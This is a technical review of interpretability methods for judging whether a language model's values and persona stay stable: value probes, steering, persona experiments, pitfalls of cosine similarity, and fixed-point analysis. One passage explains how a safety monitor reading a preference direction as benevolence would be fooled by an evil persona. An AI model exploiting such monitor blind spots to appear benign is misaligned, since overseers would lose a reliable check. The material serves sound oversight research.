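Gilg and colleagues next had Gemma play different personas, including an evil one that enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, so their preferences were mildly opposed. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions of the evil persona's choices should have shown about the same negative correlation. On activations recorded under the evil persona, the correlation was +0.243. The researchers also trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the default assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

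The simplest explanation is that the direction represents something like "the current persona favours this", whatever that persona happens to favour. Gilg and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each followed by text that carried out the request. The harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on the probe than the harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The gap did not reverse with a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model. It reversed only on Gemma, and only when the probe was applied to the assistant's text. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

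Steering also worked across personas. Pushing on both tasks moved the chance of picking the steered task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six non-default personas. On open-ended questions, a positive push raised the evil persona's evilness rating but left the default assistant's at the bottom of the scale. A safety monitor that treated this direction as a measure of benevolence would fail badly, because a high reading under the evil persona can mean enthusiasm for harm.

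The direction is only partly shared between personas. A correlation of 0.243 is low, and each probe's predictions leaned toward the preferences of the persona it was trained on. A probe trained on the default assistant did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights of a small Llama model. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, transfer between the sadist and the default assistant was close to zero both ways (−0.10 and +0.05). Researchers should therefore validate a value reading again after any substantial training.

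Gilg and colleagues also looked for a "persona-independent preference attractor", a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. They use "attractor" loosely, to mean preferences that every probe's predictions are biased toward, and they did not test whether activations return to any particular state. After they accounted for the persona that supplied the training data and the persona under test, what remained of the predictions resembled the assistant's preferences no more than it resembled those of several other personas. This is some evidence against a single underlying set of preferences.

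The direction also isn't the only one that matters for choice. When the researchers deleted it from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Deleting random directions changed more choices. Gemma can evidently make the same decisions without this direction, so an analysis of it alone could find a steady reading while other parts of the activation changed the choice.

Another experiment raises doubts about what a stable state in such a task would represent. Gilg and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the user's message from a run with the tasks in one order into a run with the order reversed. In one comparison, this flipped the choice about 84% of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones, the copied activation still flipped about 31% of choices. Part of what the model stores at that point is therefore "pick the first" or "pick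 the second", regardless of what the tasks are. If activations in a two-choice task fall into two tight clusters, some of that clustering may reflect the position of the chosen task in the prompt.

### When steering changes nothing

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) drew a conclusion about stability directly from steering. They studied ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, in six open models with up to nine billion parameters. For each value, they trained a probe on short abstract passages about it, in which GPT-4o had scored every word's relevance from 0 to 6. The probes also responded to the right values in stories about concrete events and in reasoning about decisions, though the training data contained neither.

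The researchers then steered along each probe's direction while the model judged whether an abstract passage was relevant to a value, judged whether a concrete event was relevant to it, and chose between two actions. Steering changed the judgements of events and the choices of action, but the average judgement of abstract passages stayed at about 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values work as "stable anchors", but they also say the abstract passages may lie in "safe regions" where steering has hardly any visible effect.

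The second possibility deserves more weight than the first because the comparison was uneven. The model judged nearly every abstract passage to be either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, and the 50% was an average of these extremes. For the concrete tests, Zhang and colleagues removed the items with extreme judgements. If P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a probability near 0 or 1 changes little when steering shifts z. Adding 1 to z raises a judgement at 50% to 73%, but raises one at 99% only to 99.6%. Steering could therefore have had the same underlying effect on both kinds of text and still produced a flat line for the abstract passages.

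Another possibility is that the abstract judgements do not depend on the steered direction at all. GPT-4o had instructions to use the value's name in every relevant sentence, and the abstract passages explained those sentences. A model could therefore judge whether a passage is relevant to patriotism from the presence of the word "patriotism", and steering along the probe's direction would not change its answer. The probe's success on these passages doesn't rule this out, since a model may contain information that it doesn't use for a particular judgement. Steering barely changed Qwen-3.5-122B's choices, but a sentence about cheese in the prompt did change them, so a null result from steering does not show that a model's preferences are stable.

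The two explanations predict different activations after the push. If an abstract value were an anchor in the attractor sense, the probe's reading of it should move and then return over later layers or tokens. If the judgement doesn't depend on the direction, the reading could stay displaced without changing the answer. Zhang and colleagues report the answers but not the later readings, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. A better version would use abstract passages that the model finds ambiguous, follow the probe's reading after the push, and show that some other direction can change the same judgement. Without that evidence, *BACH-V* supports the claim that value directions carry over from abstract to concrete text, but not that abstract values are stable.

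### How stable the choices are

Checking a value reading against behaviour can be no more reliable than the measure of that behaviour, and researchers measure stable behaviour in several ways. Ipsative stability means that one individual keeps the same order of values. Rank-order stability means that the members of a group keep the same order on a given value. In Kovač and colleagues' example, Jack always values tradition more than Jane does. They had each model play 60 characters from Tolkien's books, ranked the characters on each value after chats on different topics, and correlated the rankings. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable model, at 0.43, while the two GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.20 and 0.15. With 50 real people as personas, Mixtral reached 0.50. The scores fell as conversations grew longer.

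These models date from 2024 or before, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between the measures still matters. Mixtral's ipsative score with no persona was about twice its rank-order score for Tolkien's characters. Neither measure can detect every value weakening by the same amount, because that doesn't change the correlation between rankings, so a model could become indifferent to everything and still look perfectly stable.

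Whether training makes values more stable also depends on the measure. In Kovač and colleagues' results, every model with instruction or chat training had higher ipsative stability than its base version. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), which used different measures, base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Large models were more consistent on less controversial questions, and about as consistent overall as the study's 165 human participants, whose answers also varied.

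Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered every question ten times, and the flip rate is the percentage of questions on which its answer changed at least once. In one set of questions, the model rated how similar it was to a described person on a six-point scale. In the other, it chose between two actions that served different values in each of 1,613 scenarios. In a separate test, the model wrote about each question in free text ten times, and the researchers counted how often its stance stayed the same.

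| Model | Flip rate, questionnaire | Flip rate, choice of action | Same stance in free text, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% |

How stable Mistral-7B looks depends on the measure, ranging from perfectly stable to the least stable of the models. It always gave the same questionnaire answer when a prompt was repeated, but kept its original answer only about 21% of the time after small changes to the prompts. In free text, it held one stance on only one question in ten. Some of the free-text inconsistency arose because models repeated the question without taking a side. Even so, a probe validated against Mistral's repeated questionnaire answers would be matched to answers that a typing error could change.

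Stable choices can have other uninteresting causes, such as a bias towards an option's position. Llama-3-8B tended to favour the second option. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, it chose the same action as before only 36% of the time. It also changed its choice in 91.9% of the decision scenarios after one round of persuasion by another copy of itself.

Flip rates can also exaggerate instability. In the utility model that Gilg and colleagues used, a lead of 1.5 gives the preferred option a 93% chance on each try, so the chance of at least one different answer in ten tries is about 50%. A model whose preferences never changed could therefore have a flip rate of 50% just because it draws its answers at random from fixed probabilities. Estimating those probabilities and checking whether they change between contexts is a fairer way to measure stability.

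A model's stable answers about its values may also be poor predictors of its actions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen et al., 2025) compared several ways of eliciting values from models and found that the results of every method correlated only weakly with the models' preferences between actions. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) compared value preferences across responses of different lengths and concluded that consistent expression of values still needs more robust methods. The best way to validate a reading is therefore to test it against the model's choices between actions, using the format and response length the researcher cares about and varying the order of the options.

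### Comparing readings with choices

A good probe's reading should change when the model's preferences change. In the experiments with cheese and the evil persona, the preferences had really changed, so a steady reading would have been wrong. But a reading can also change for reasons unrelated to preferences, such as a new topic, and some readings invert in the middle of a chat. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure readings and choices in the same contexts.

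| | Choices stay the same | Choices shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stays the same | This is what a stable value would look like. A constant prompt, topic or preference for one position could produce the same result, so the context has to vary. | The reading misses whatever changed the choice. The model may decide through other directions, or the probe may detect the topic and not the preference. |
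| Reading shifts | The reading may be following the topic or the instructions. The preference may also have changed by too little to alter an easy choice. | The preference may really have changed, with the reading tracking it correctly. Greater obedience to the prompt could also have moved both. |

A shifting reading with stable choices is the easiest combination to misjudge. Suppose task A has a utility of 4 and task B a utility of 1. The model picks A 99.9% of the time. If A's utility then falls to 3, the model still picks it 98% of the time, and a test with a few dozen trials would probably detect no difference. But the preference for A over B has weakened by a third, and a good probe should detect that. If B's utility were 3.5 instead, the same fall would reduce how often the model picks A from 69% to 31%. Close choices like this one can show whether the reading is wrong or the behaviour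 only seemed stable.

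## Why tracking cosine similarity misleads

Finding and validating a value direction takes work, and a common shortcut avoids it. A researcher saves an activation early in a conversation, compares later activations with it, and calls the model stable if they stay similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

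*SPASM* (2026) uses this procedure on text. At set turns in a long conversation, it asks a model playing a persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation. A separate program converts each answer to a vector, and the persona's drift is the cosine distance between the current answer and the first one. Repeating the questions prevents a change of subject from looking like a change of persona. But a small distance means little without a comparison, such as the distance between the answers of two different personas, and the comparison matters even more for activations.

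### A shared component can hide a reversal

Suppose that every activation at some layer contains a large component that has nothing to do with values. Let c be the direction of that component and v a value direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An activation that expresses the value is h = 10c + v, and one that expresses its opposite is h′ = 10c − v. Their product h · h′ is 100 − 1 = 99, and each has length √101, so

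cos(h, h′) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

The value has completely reversed, and the shortcut reports near-perfect stability.

Real activations often contain a large shared component, which crowds them into a narrow cone. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between randomly paired activations. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found averages from 0.86 to 0.99 in 21 models, at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most (*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*). Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) found averages from 0.74 to 0.98 across all the layers of three models trained on code (*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*).

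The baseline varies widely between models and between kinds of activation. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 in a Pythia model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gave ten unrelated sentences to Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The average cosine was 0.9999 between the final internal states but 0.453 between averages of the token outputs. A cosine of 0.95 would therefore be far above the baseline in the Llama model but below it in Mamba's final states.

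A researcher should therefore at least report the baseline cosine similarity μ for unrelated inputs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also corrects for it, by rescaling the cosine to (cos − μ)/(1 − μ). A raw value of 0.95 then becomes 0.94 if the baseline is 0.2, but only 0.17 if the baseline is 0.94. When the baseline is very close to 1, there may be too little variation left to measure. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), the base version of Gemma-3 1B had an anisotropy of 0.997, and its arrangement of emotions did not seem to resemble that of any of the other eleven models (correlations of 0.17 to 0.25). The instruction-tuned version had an anisotropy of 0.982, and its correlations with the same models were mostly between 0.53 and 0.63. The study treats the base model's apparent difference from the others as a measurement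 error.

Anisotropic models are not necessarily defective. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found anisotropy in most of the speech and image transformers they tested, and a tendency toward it even in an untrained transformer block. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, the two model families that transferred skills best between languages were also the most anisotropic.

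#### Subtracting the mean

The standard remedy is centring, or subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine. In the example, the average of h and h′ is 10c. Subtracting it leaves v and −v, whose cosine is −1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calls centring necessary for its comparisons in GPT-2, Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen-3 models. In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), a set of comparisons at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 had raw cosines between 0.53 and 0.92, and after centring they were between −0.01 and 0.06.

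The centred cosine depends on which activations are averaged. If they all come from one conversation in which the model's value never changes, the average contains the value, and subtracting it removes what the researcher wanted to measure. If they are only the two activations being compared, the centred cosine is −1 whatever they contain. Averaging over a large and varied set of conversations, including some in which the value is absent or reversed, works better.

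Centring activations on a reasonable average can still make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) checked whether distances between a model's activations for 169 demographic groups matched differences in survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But the paper's main comparisons were between groups of the same type, and centring lowered the correlation within all three types tested, so the paper kept the uncentred activations.

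Uncentred cosines have already made one claim of stability harder to judge. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, and two training runs often produce different dictionaries. An "archetypal" variant seemed to solve this, because its dictionaries agreed closely between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the points these dictionaries start from had an average cosine of 0.362 with one another before centring and 0.002 after. They compare the effect to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth.

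The more serious flaw was that both runs had started from the same dictionary. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts, the archetypal dictionaries ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, and ordinary ones about 0.17. The same problem can arise with conversations, because two runs with the same opening prompt start out nearly identical and may still be similar ten turns later for that reason alone. Evidence of an attractor has to come from runs that start apart and converge.

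### A few numbers can decide the result

Sometimes most of the shared component sits in one or two of the thousands of numbers in an activation. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed this by splitting the cosine into a contribution from each dimension i:

CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one from each dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each dimension's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four older models. In two layers of XLNet, which has 768 dimensions, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. They called dimensions like this "rogue dimensions".

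In XLNet's final layer, one rogue dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 values add up to about 455. Two tokens with the average value in that dimension and unrelated values in the rest would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

Rogue dimensions vary a lot as well as being large, so they can dominate changes in cosine similarity. A large constant would be fairly harmless, since it would raise every cosine by a similar amount and changes would still reflect the other dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension from XLNet's final layer, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original ones. They also set dimensions to zero one at a time and found that the ones that dominated the cosine were not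 the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

The severity of this problem varies among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no larger than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The extreme dimensions also have a function. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), those in the last layer of many models push the model toward predicting frequent words, so a steady cosine similarity at that layer may partly show that a model keeps favouring common words.

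Timkey and van Schijndel addressed this problem by standardising each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Brzozowski and Chung object that rescaling along individual axes of the residual stream is unjustified because those axes are arbitrary, and they consider centring (subtracting the mean) sufficient. Centring may not be enough for rogue dimensions, because it removes their large means but not their large variances.

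Whitening avoids the arbitrary axes by rescaling along the directions in which activations actually vary. The version in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) computes

w_i = (h − μ) · e_i / √(λ_i + ε),

where μ is now the mean activation, e_i is the i-th direction of variation, λ_i is the variance along it and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A direction with a standard deviation of 10 then counts no more than one with a standard deviation of 1. The drawback is that directions containing only noise count equally too.

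Whitening also needs a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a safety direction with another direction after whitening with 600 activations per layer, and reports cosines that fall from +0.47 in the first layer to −0.23 in layer 30. 600 activations can vary in at most 599 directions around their mean. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the constant added to the variances sets the scale in all the other directions, so the figures would be more convincing if they held for several values of that constant. A simple check on any cosine result is to delete the few largest dimensions and see whether the conclusion still holds.

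### Neighbouring layers look alike

When an attractor analysis treats the layers as steps of the iterated process, high similarity between consecutive layers can look like convergence. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that cosine similarity between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B was often close to 1, which they attribute to anisotropy. The residual stream also raises the similarity, because each layer adds its output to what is already there.

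The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers can be high even when the state changes a lot over the whole model. Suppose that each layer adds a step 30% as long as the current vector and at right angles to everything before it. The cosine between neighbouring layers is then 1/√1.09, or about 0.96, but over 32 layers the cosine between the first vector and the last falls to 1/1.09¹⁶, or about 0.25. *OrthoRank* (2025) observed this pattern in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and *Write Back the Δ* (2026) likewise found that neighbouring states are very similar while the changes accumulate with depth.

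*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) calls a group of late layers "idle" because the similarity between neighbouring layers exceeds 95%. Experiments by Csordás and colleagues give reason to doubt that label. When they skipped late layers in Llama 3.1 70B, the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped earlier ones.

A better measurement is the update f_l = h(l+1) − h(l), which would be zero at a fixed point. Csordás and colleagues found that the length of the update relative to the state dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again in the last few layers. The cosine between update and state also changed sign near the middle. Much of the first half of the network erased part of the existing state, and the second half strengthened it. Cosines between neighbouring states did not show these changes.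 Part of the drop in relative length occurs because the state itself grows. This growth can also make a perturbation seem to fade when nothing has corrected it.

When measuring similarity between whole sets of states, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how much redundancy would arise just from layers adding their outputs to the residual stream, and counts only the redundancy beyond that.

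### Longer texts look more alike

Many studies average the activations of all the tokens in a text before comparing texts. This is mean pooling, and it makes longer texts look more similar whatever they contain. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's activation as a shared vector μ plus random noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the average moves closer to μ. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

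1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)], with ρ = σ²d / |μ|²,

where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the size of the noise in each. Mitra and Kumar ran a simulation with d = 4,096, |μ| = 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ about 41. With those settings, the formula gives a cosine of 0.20 for two texts of ten tokens, 0.71 for 100 tokens and 0.96 for 1,000 tokens.

Real texts show the same effect. Earlier research had reported that code models represent various programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar found that in four such models, the ratio of program lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in similarity to Python. In Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variation in similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations. Diera and colleagues found that in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, the apparent similarity of programming languages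 to English had a rank correlation of 0.96 with program length.

Averaging over a whole conversation makes this worse. If turns are equally long, 95% of the tokens in the average after turn 20 were already in the average after turn 19, so the two averages would be close even if the model's values had changed in the last turn. Averaging only the newest response and comparing responses of similar length is safer. Diera and colleagues, for example, compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters. Researchers can also ask the same question at each point in the conversation and compare the activations at the last token before the answer.

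Mitra and Kumar recommend replacing the cosine with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of activations with the pattern in another. But Holmström and colleagues found that CKA did not predict how well models shared skills across languages. Models that differed greatly in this ability had CKA scores between 0.58 and 0.73.

### Measuring the value directly

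Even after a researcher has dealt with the shared component, the rogue dimensions and the length of the text, cosine similarity still measures change in every direction at once and ignores how strongly the model holds a value. The alternative is to subtract μ from the activation and project the result onto a validated value direction, which gives the value reading v · (h − μ). The table starts from h = 10c + v, with μ = 10c, and compares the measures for three kinds of change. The vector t represents a new topic and is at right angles to both c and v.

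| Change | New activation | Raw cosine | Centred cosine | Value reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value reverses | 10c − v | 0.98 | −1 | 1 → −1 |
| Value weakens by half | 10c + 0.5v | 0.999 | 1 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Topic changes, value stays | 10c + v + 5t | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 → 1 |

The raw cosine shows the largest shift when the topic changes, although the value is the same. Centring reveals the reversal of the value but not its weakening, and it makes the change of topic look even more like a change in the value. Only the value reading is correct in all three cases.

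Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and how much information this loses depends on the model. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used movement between activations to predict whether a model's answer was correct. In Qwen3 reasoning models, the distance moved was a much better predictor than cosine similarity, which often did worse than chance when it compared successive tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine similarity sometimes predicted correctness as well as distance did, or better.

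*The Assistant Axis* tracks personas by averaging the activations for each response and projecting the average onto the main direction along which a model's roles differ. The projections stayed steady during coding conversations but often moved away from the default assistant during therapy and philosophy conversations. Some writing conversations started with low projections and then moved back toward the assistant. Cosine similarity with the first turn would have dropped in both the therapy and the writing conversations, without showing that they drifted in opposite directions.

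A projection can still pick up the shared component if the value direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.1 with c. If the shared component grows from 10 to 12 over a long conversation, the reading rises by 0.2 although the value has not changed. Running neutral conversations of the same length shows how much the reading moves when nothing in the conversation bears on the value.

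*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) has a good example of such a control. The paper looked for layers that undo part of the previous layer's update, which would make the cosine between the two updates negative. To see how negative a cosine could be by chance, it paired updates from different tokens. The cosines of these pairs had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the paper's cutoff of −0.1 was about three standard deviations below the chance mean. All these methods assume that the activations come from one model, because the axes of two models may be rotated relative to each other.

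### Fifteen documents and an attractor

*Identity as Attractor* shows how much the choice of measurement can matter. Vasilenko took a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that describes the identity, drives and memory of an AI agent called YAR. He compared this document and seven paraphrases of it with documents of similar length and layout for seven other agents, including a financial analyst, a legal advisor and a fitness coach. He ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the model's activations over all tokens at three of its 32 layers. The table gives mean cosine distances and standard deviations.

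| Layer | Among the eight YAR documents | Between YAR and other agents | Similarity of YAR to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 ± 0.0032 | 0.0260 ± 0.0036 | 0.974 |
| 16 | 0.0121 ± 0.0034 | 0.0329 ± 0.0057 | 0.967 |
| 24 | 0.0070 ± 0.0022 | 0.0221 ± 0.0039 | 0.978 |

The YAR documents clustered at every layer, on Gemma 2 9B as well. But the last column shows why the shortcut needs a control. If a different agent's document replaced the YAR document, the similarity would still be about 0.97, and the identity would look stable.

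The length of a document affected distance far more than which agent it described. Vasilenko also took 30 random excerpts of about 88 words from the YAR document. At layer 8, their mean distance from the average YAR document was 0.583, more than twenty times the distance between YAR and a full document for another agent.

Layout explains some of the clustering. Vasilenko wrote three further documents with YAR's exact headings and command format but different agents. On Llama, these closed about a third of the gap between the two groups at layer 16 and a quarter at layer 24. On Gemma, they closed almost none of it at layer 24. Content therefore accounts for most of the effect, but it need not be about identity, since paraphrases of the financial analyst's document clustered too. Vasilenko acknowledges that this kind of clustering is a general property of language models. He also found that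 YAR's paraphrases clustered more tightly than the analyst's, and he suggests that a richer document leaves a more specific fingerprint. But the YAR document had about four times as many words, and if the token counts differed similarly, mean pooling alone would tend to make its paraphrases cluster more tightly.

The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat overlapping pairs of documents as independent. The comparison uses 28 distances among YAR documents and 56 between YAR documents and those of other agents, and each YAR document appears in 14 of those 84 pairs. The t-tests gave p-values as low as 10⁻³⁶. A test that shuffles the documents' group labels cannot give a p-value below about 0.00016, because there are only 6,435 ways to divide 15 documents into groups of eight and seven. The groups are so well separated that such a test would probably come close to that limit,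 which would still be strong evidence that the paraphrases cluster.

The reported effect sizes also don't match the table. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. The means and deviations in the table give values of 4.4, 4.1 and 4.4, but Vasilenko reports about 1.9. His figures are consistent with dividing by the standard deviation of all 84 distances together. That deviation includes the gap between the groups, so the result can never exceed 2.12 here, however far apart they are. For documents cut to 512 tokens, he reports 3.09 to 3.99, which must come from a different calculation. He concludes that cutting the documents amplified the effect, but compared with the recalculated values, cutting them probably weakened it.

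Vasilenko also takes the smaller distances at layer 24 as consistent with convergence toward an attractor. On Llama, distances among YAR documents fell by 34% between layers 8 and 24, and distances to other agents fell by 15%. On Gemma, they fell by 23% and 30% respectively, so the YAR documents did not move closer together relative to the rest.

His last-token results support his decision to claim only that the documents cluster, not that anything pulls a token's activation toward a fixed point. When he used only the last token of each full document, the mean distance at layer 8 was 0.234 among YAR documents and 0.238 between YAR and other agents. None of his last-token comparisons showed a significant difference at any layer, whether or not he cut the documents.

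Vasilenko attributes the null result at the last token to what that token's activation represents, which is what should come next, while the document's meaning is spread over all its tokens. This is plausible, particularly for documents cut off in the middle of different sentences. It would also count against the attractor controlling behaviour, because the model generates its next token from the activation at the last position. But the null result comes from raw cosines, which can miss a small difference in identity as easily as a reversed value. A fairer test would end every document with the same question, centre the last token's activations and project them onto a direction that predicts how the agents answer.

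## Finding fixed points

A value reading shows what an activation represents at one moment, but not whether the system would stay in that state. Researchers don't have the equations for a brain circuit, so they have to infer its stability from recordings and perturbations. With an artificial network, they know the exact update rule and can search directly for fixed points, the states that the rule leaves unchanged.

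Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the search method that later studies build on. They designed it for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single state vector forward. The same function updates that vector at every step:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h is the state, x is the current input and training has fixed the weights inside F.

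### Searching for states that do not move

Running a network until it stops changing finds only stable fixed points. Many networks also have saddles, which are fixed points that attract the state from most directions but repel it along a few, so a running network almost never stops at one. A mountain pass is a saddle. A ball can roll down to it from the peaks on either side, but the slightest push then sends it into one of the valleys.

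Sussillo and Barak's method finds both kinds because it doesn't follow the network's own motion. It looks for states that minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²,

which is half the squared length of the step the network would take from h. At a fixed point q is zero, and everywhere else it is positive. (Their own formula is for networks that change continuously. F is then a velocity, and q resembles kinetic energy.)

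The researcher runs the network on its normal task and saves several hundred of the states it visits. Starting from each saved state, an optimiser makes small changes to h to reduce q, holding the weights and the input x constant. A state where q reaches zero, within numerical precision, is a fixed point, while one where q is very small but not zero is a slow point, meaning that the state barely moves. The search starts from visited states because q can have many minima, and a fixed point in a region the network never enters does not explain its behaviour.

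The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each point, the matrix saying how a small change in the state changes the next state:

J_ij = ∂F_i / ∂h_j.

A small displacement δ from a fixed point becomes about Jδ after one step and J²δ after two. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so it shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. The fixed point is stable if |λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue, and it is a saddle if at least one is above 1 and the rest are below 1.

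The time constant, −1/ln|λ|, is about 50 steps at |λ| = 0.98. Nair and colleagues used the same quantity for the mouse hypothalamus. Eigenvalues describe only how the system behaves after small displacements, so they don't show how wide the basin is.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels, which makes eight possible memories. Searching from 600 states the network had visited, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. They then took a pulse that normally flips one memory and varied its strength from zero to full. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle before it fell back, until one was strong enough to carry it past the saddle to the new memory. If a model held a value at an attractor,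 the nearest saddle would therefore show how hard a push the value could withstand.

A network can use slow points in place of fixed points to hold information. Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to hold two numbers. It held them on a plane made up almost entirely of slow points, with only two true fixed points. States on the plane drifted visibly over 1,000 seconds of simulated time but hardly moved over 30 seconds, about the length of a normal trial. Whether such a state is stable depends on how long it has to last, so a claim that a model's values are stable should include the number of tokens or turns it covers.

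*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) uses this method, starting from 1,000 states in each of two memory periods. It keeps the 100 slowest points from each period and computes the largest eigenvalue at each point. Any network will have 100 slowest points, however fast they are, so the values of q matter as much as the eigenvalues, and the study analyses both.

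### How an input can remove an attractor

A network with a single unit shows why the input has to stay in the formula. Suppose its state x changes by the rule

x → tanh(2x + b),

where b is a constant input and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With b = 0 there are three fixed points. The Jacobian of a one-unit network is just the slope of the rule, which at a fixed point is 2(1 − x²). At x = 0 the slope is 2, so this point is unstable. At x ≈ 0.96 and x ≈ −0.96 it is about 0.17, so both points are stable, and a small push away from either almost vanishes within two steps. Suppose the positive state stands for honesty and the negative one for flattery. An analyst would conclude that honesty is a strong attractor.

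As b falls below zero, the positive stable point and the unstable point move toward each other. They meet when b ≈ −0.53, at x ≈ 0.71, where the slope is exactly 1. For any lower b, neither point exists, and every starting state ends near −1. Likewise, the negative stable point disappears when b rises above about 0.53. The weights stay the same throughout, so changing the input alone can remove an attractor.

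The fixed point's disappearance can be hard to notice. If x starts at 0.96 and b drops to −0.6, x is still at 0.70 after five steps and moving by less than 0.04 per step. Someone who stopped the test there would probably conclude that the state was slightly weaker but stable. However, x crosses zero at the twelfth step and is at −0.99 three steps later. Sussillo and Barak use the term "ghost" for the slow region that a vanished fixed point leaves behind.

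The result also depends on when the input ends. If b returns to 0 after eleven steps, x is still positive and climbs back to 0.96. If b returns to 0 after twelve, x settles at −0.96 and stays there. A temporary input can therefore cause a permanent change without changing any weights.

The same dependence on input appears in larger networks. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input. They found a fixed point at the centre of each wave's trajectory, and it existed only under that wave's input. A language model's system prompt stays in place throughout a conversation, much as b does, so changing the prompt could move or remove a fixed point.

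### A line attractor for sentiment

The method has worked on networks that process language. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and two sets of film reviews. To find fixed points, they set the input to zero, which is close to the average word vector, and counted any state with q below 10⁻⁸ as a fixed point.

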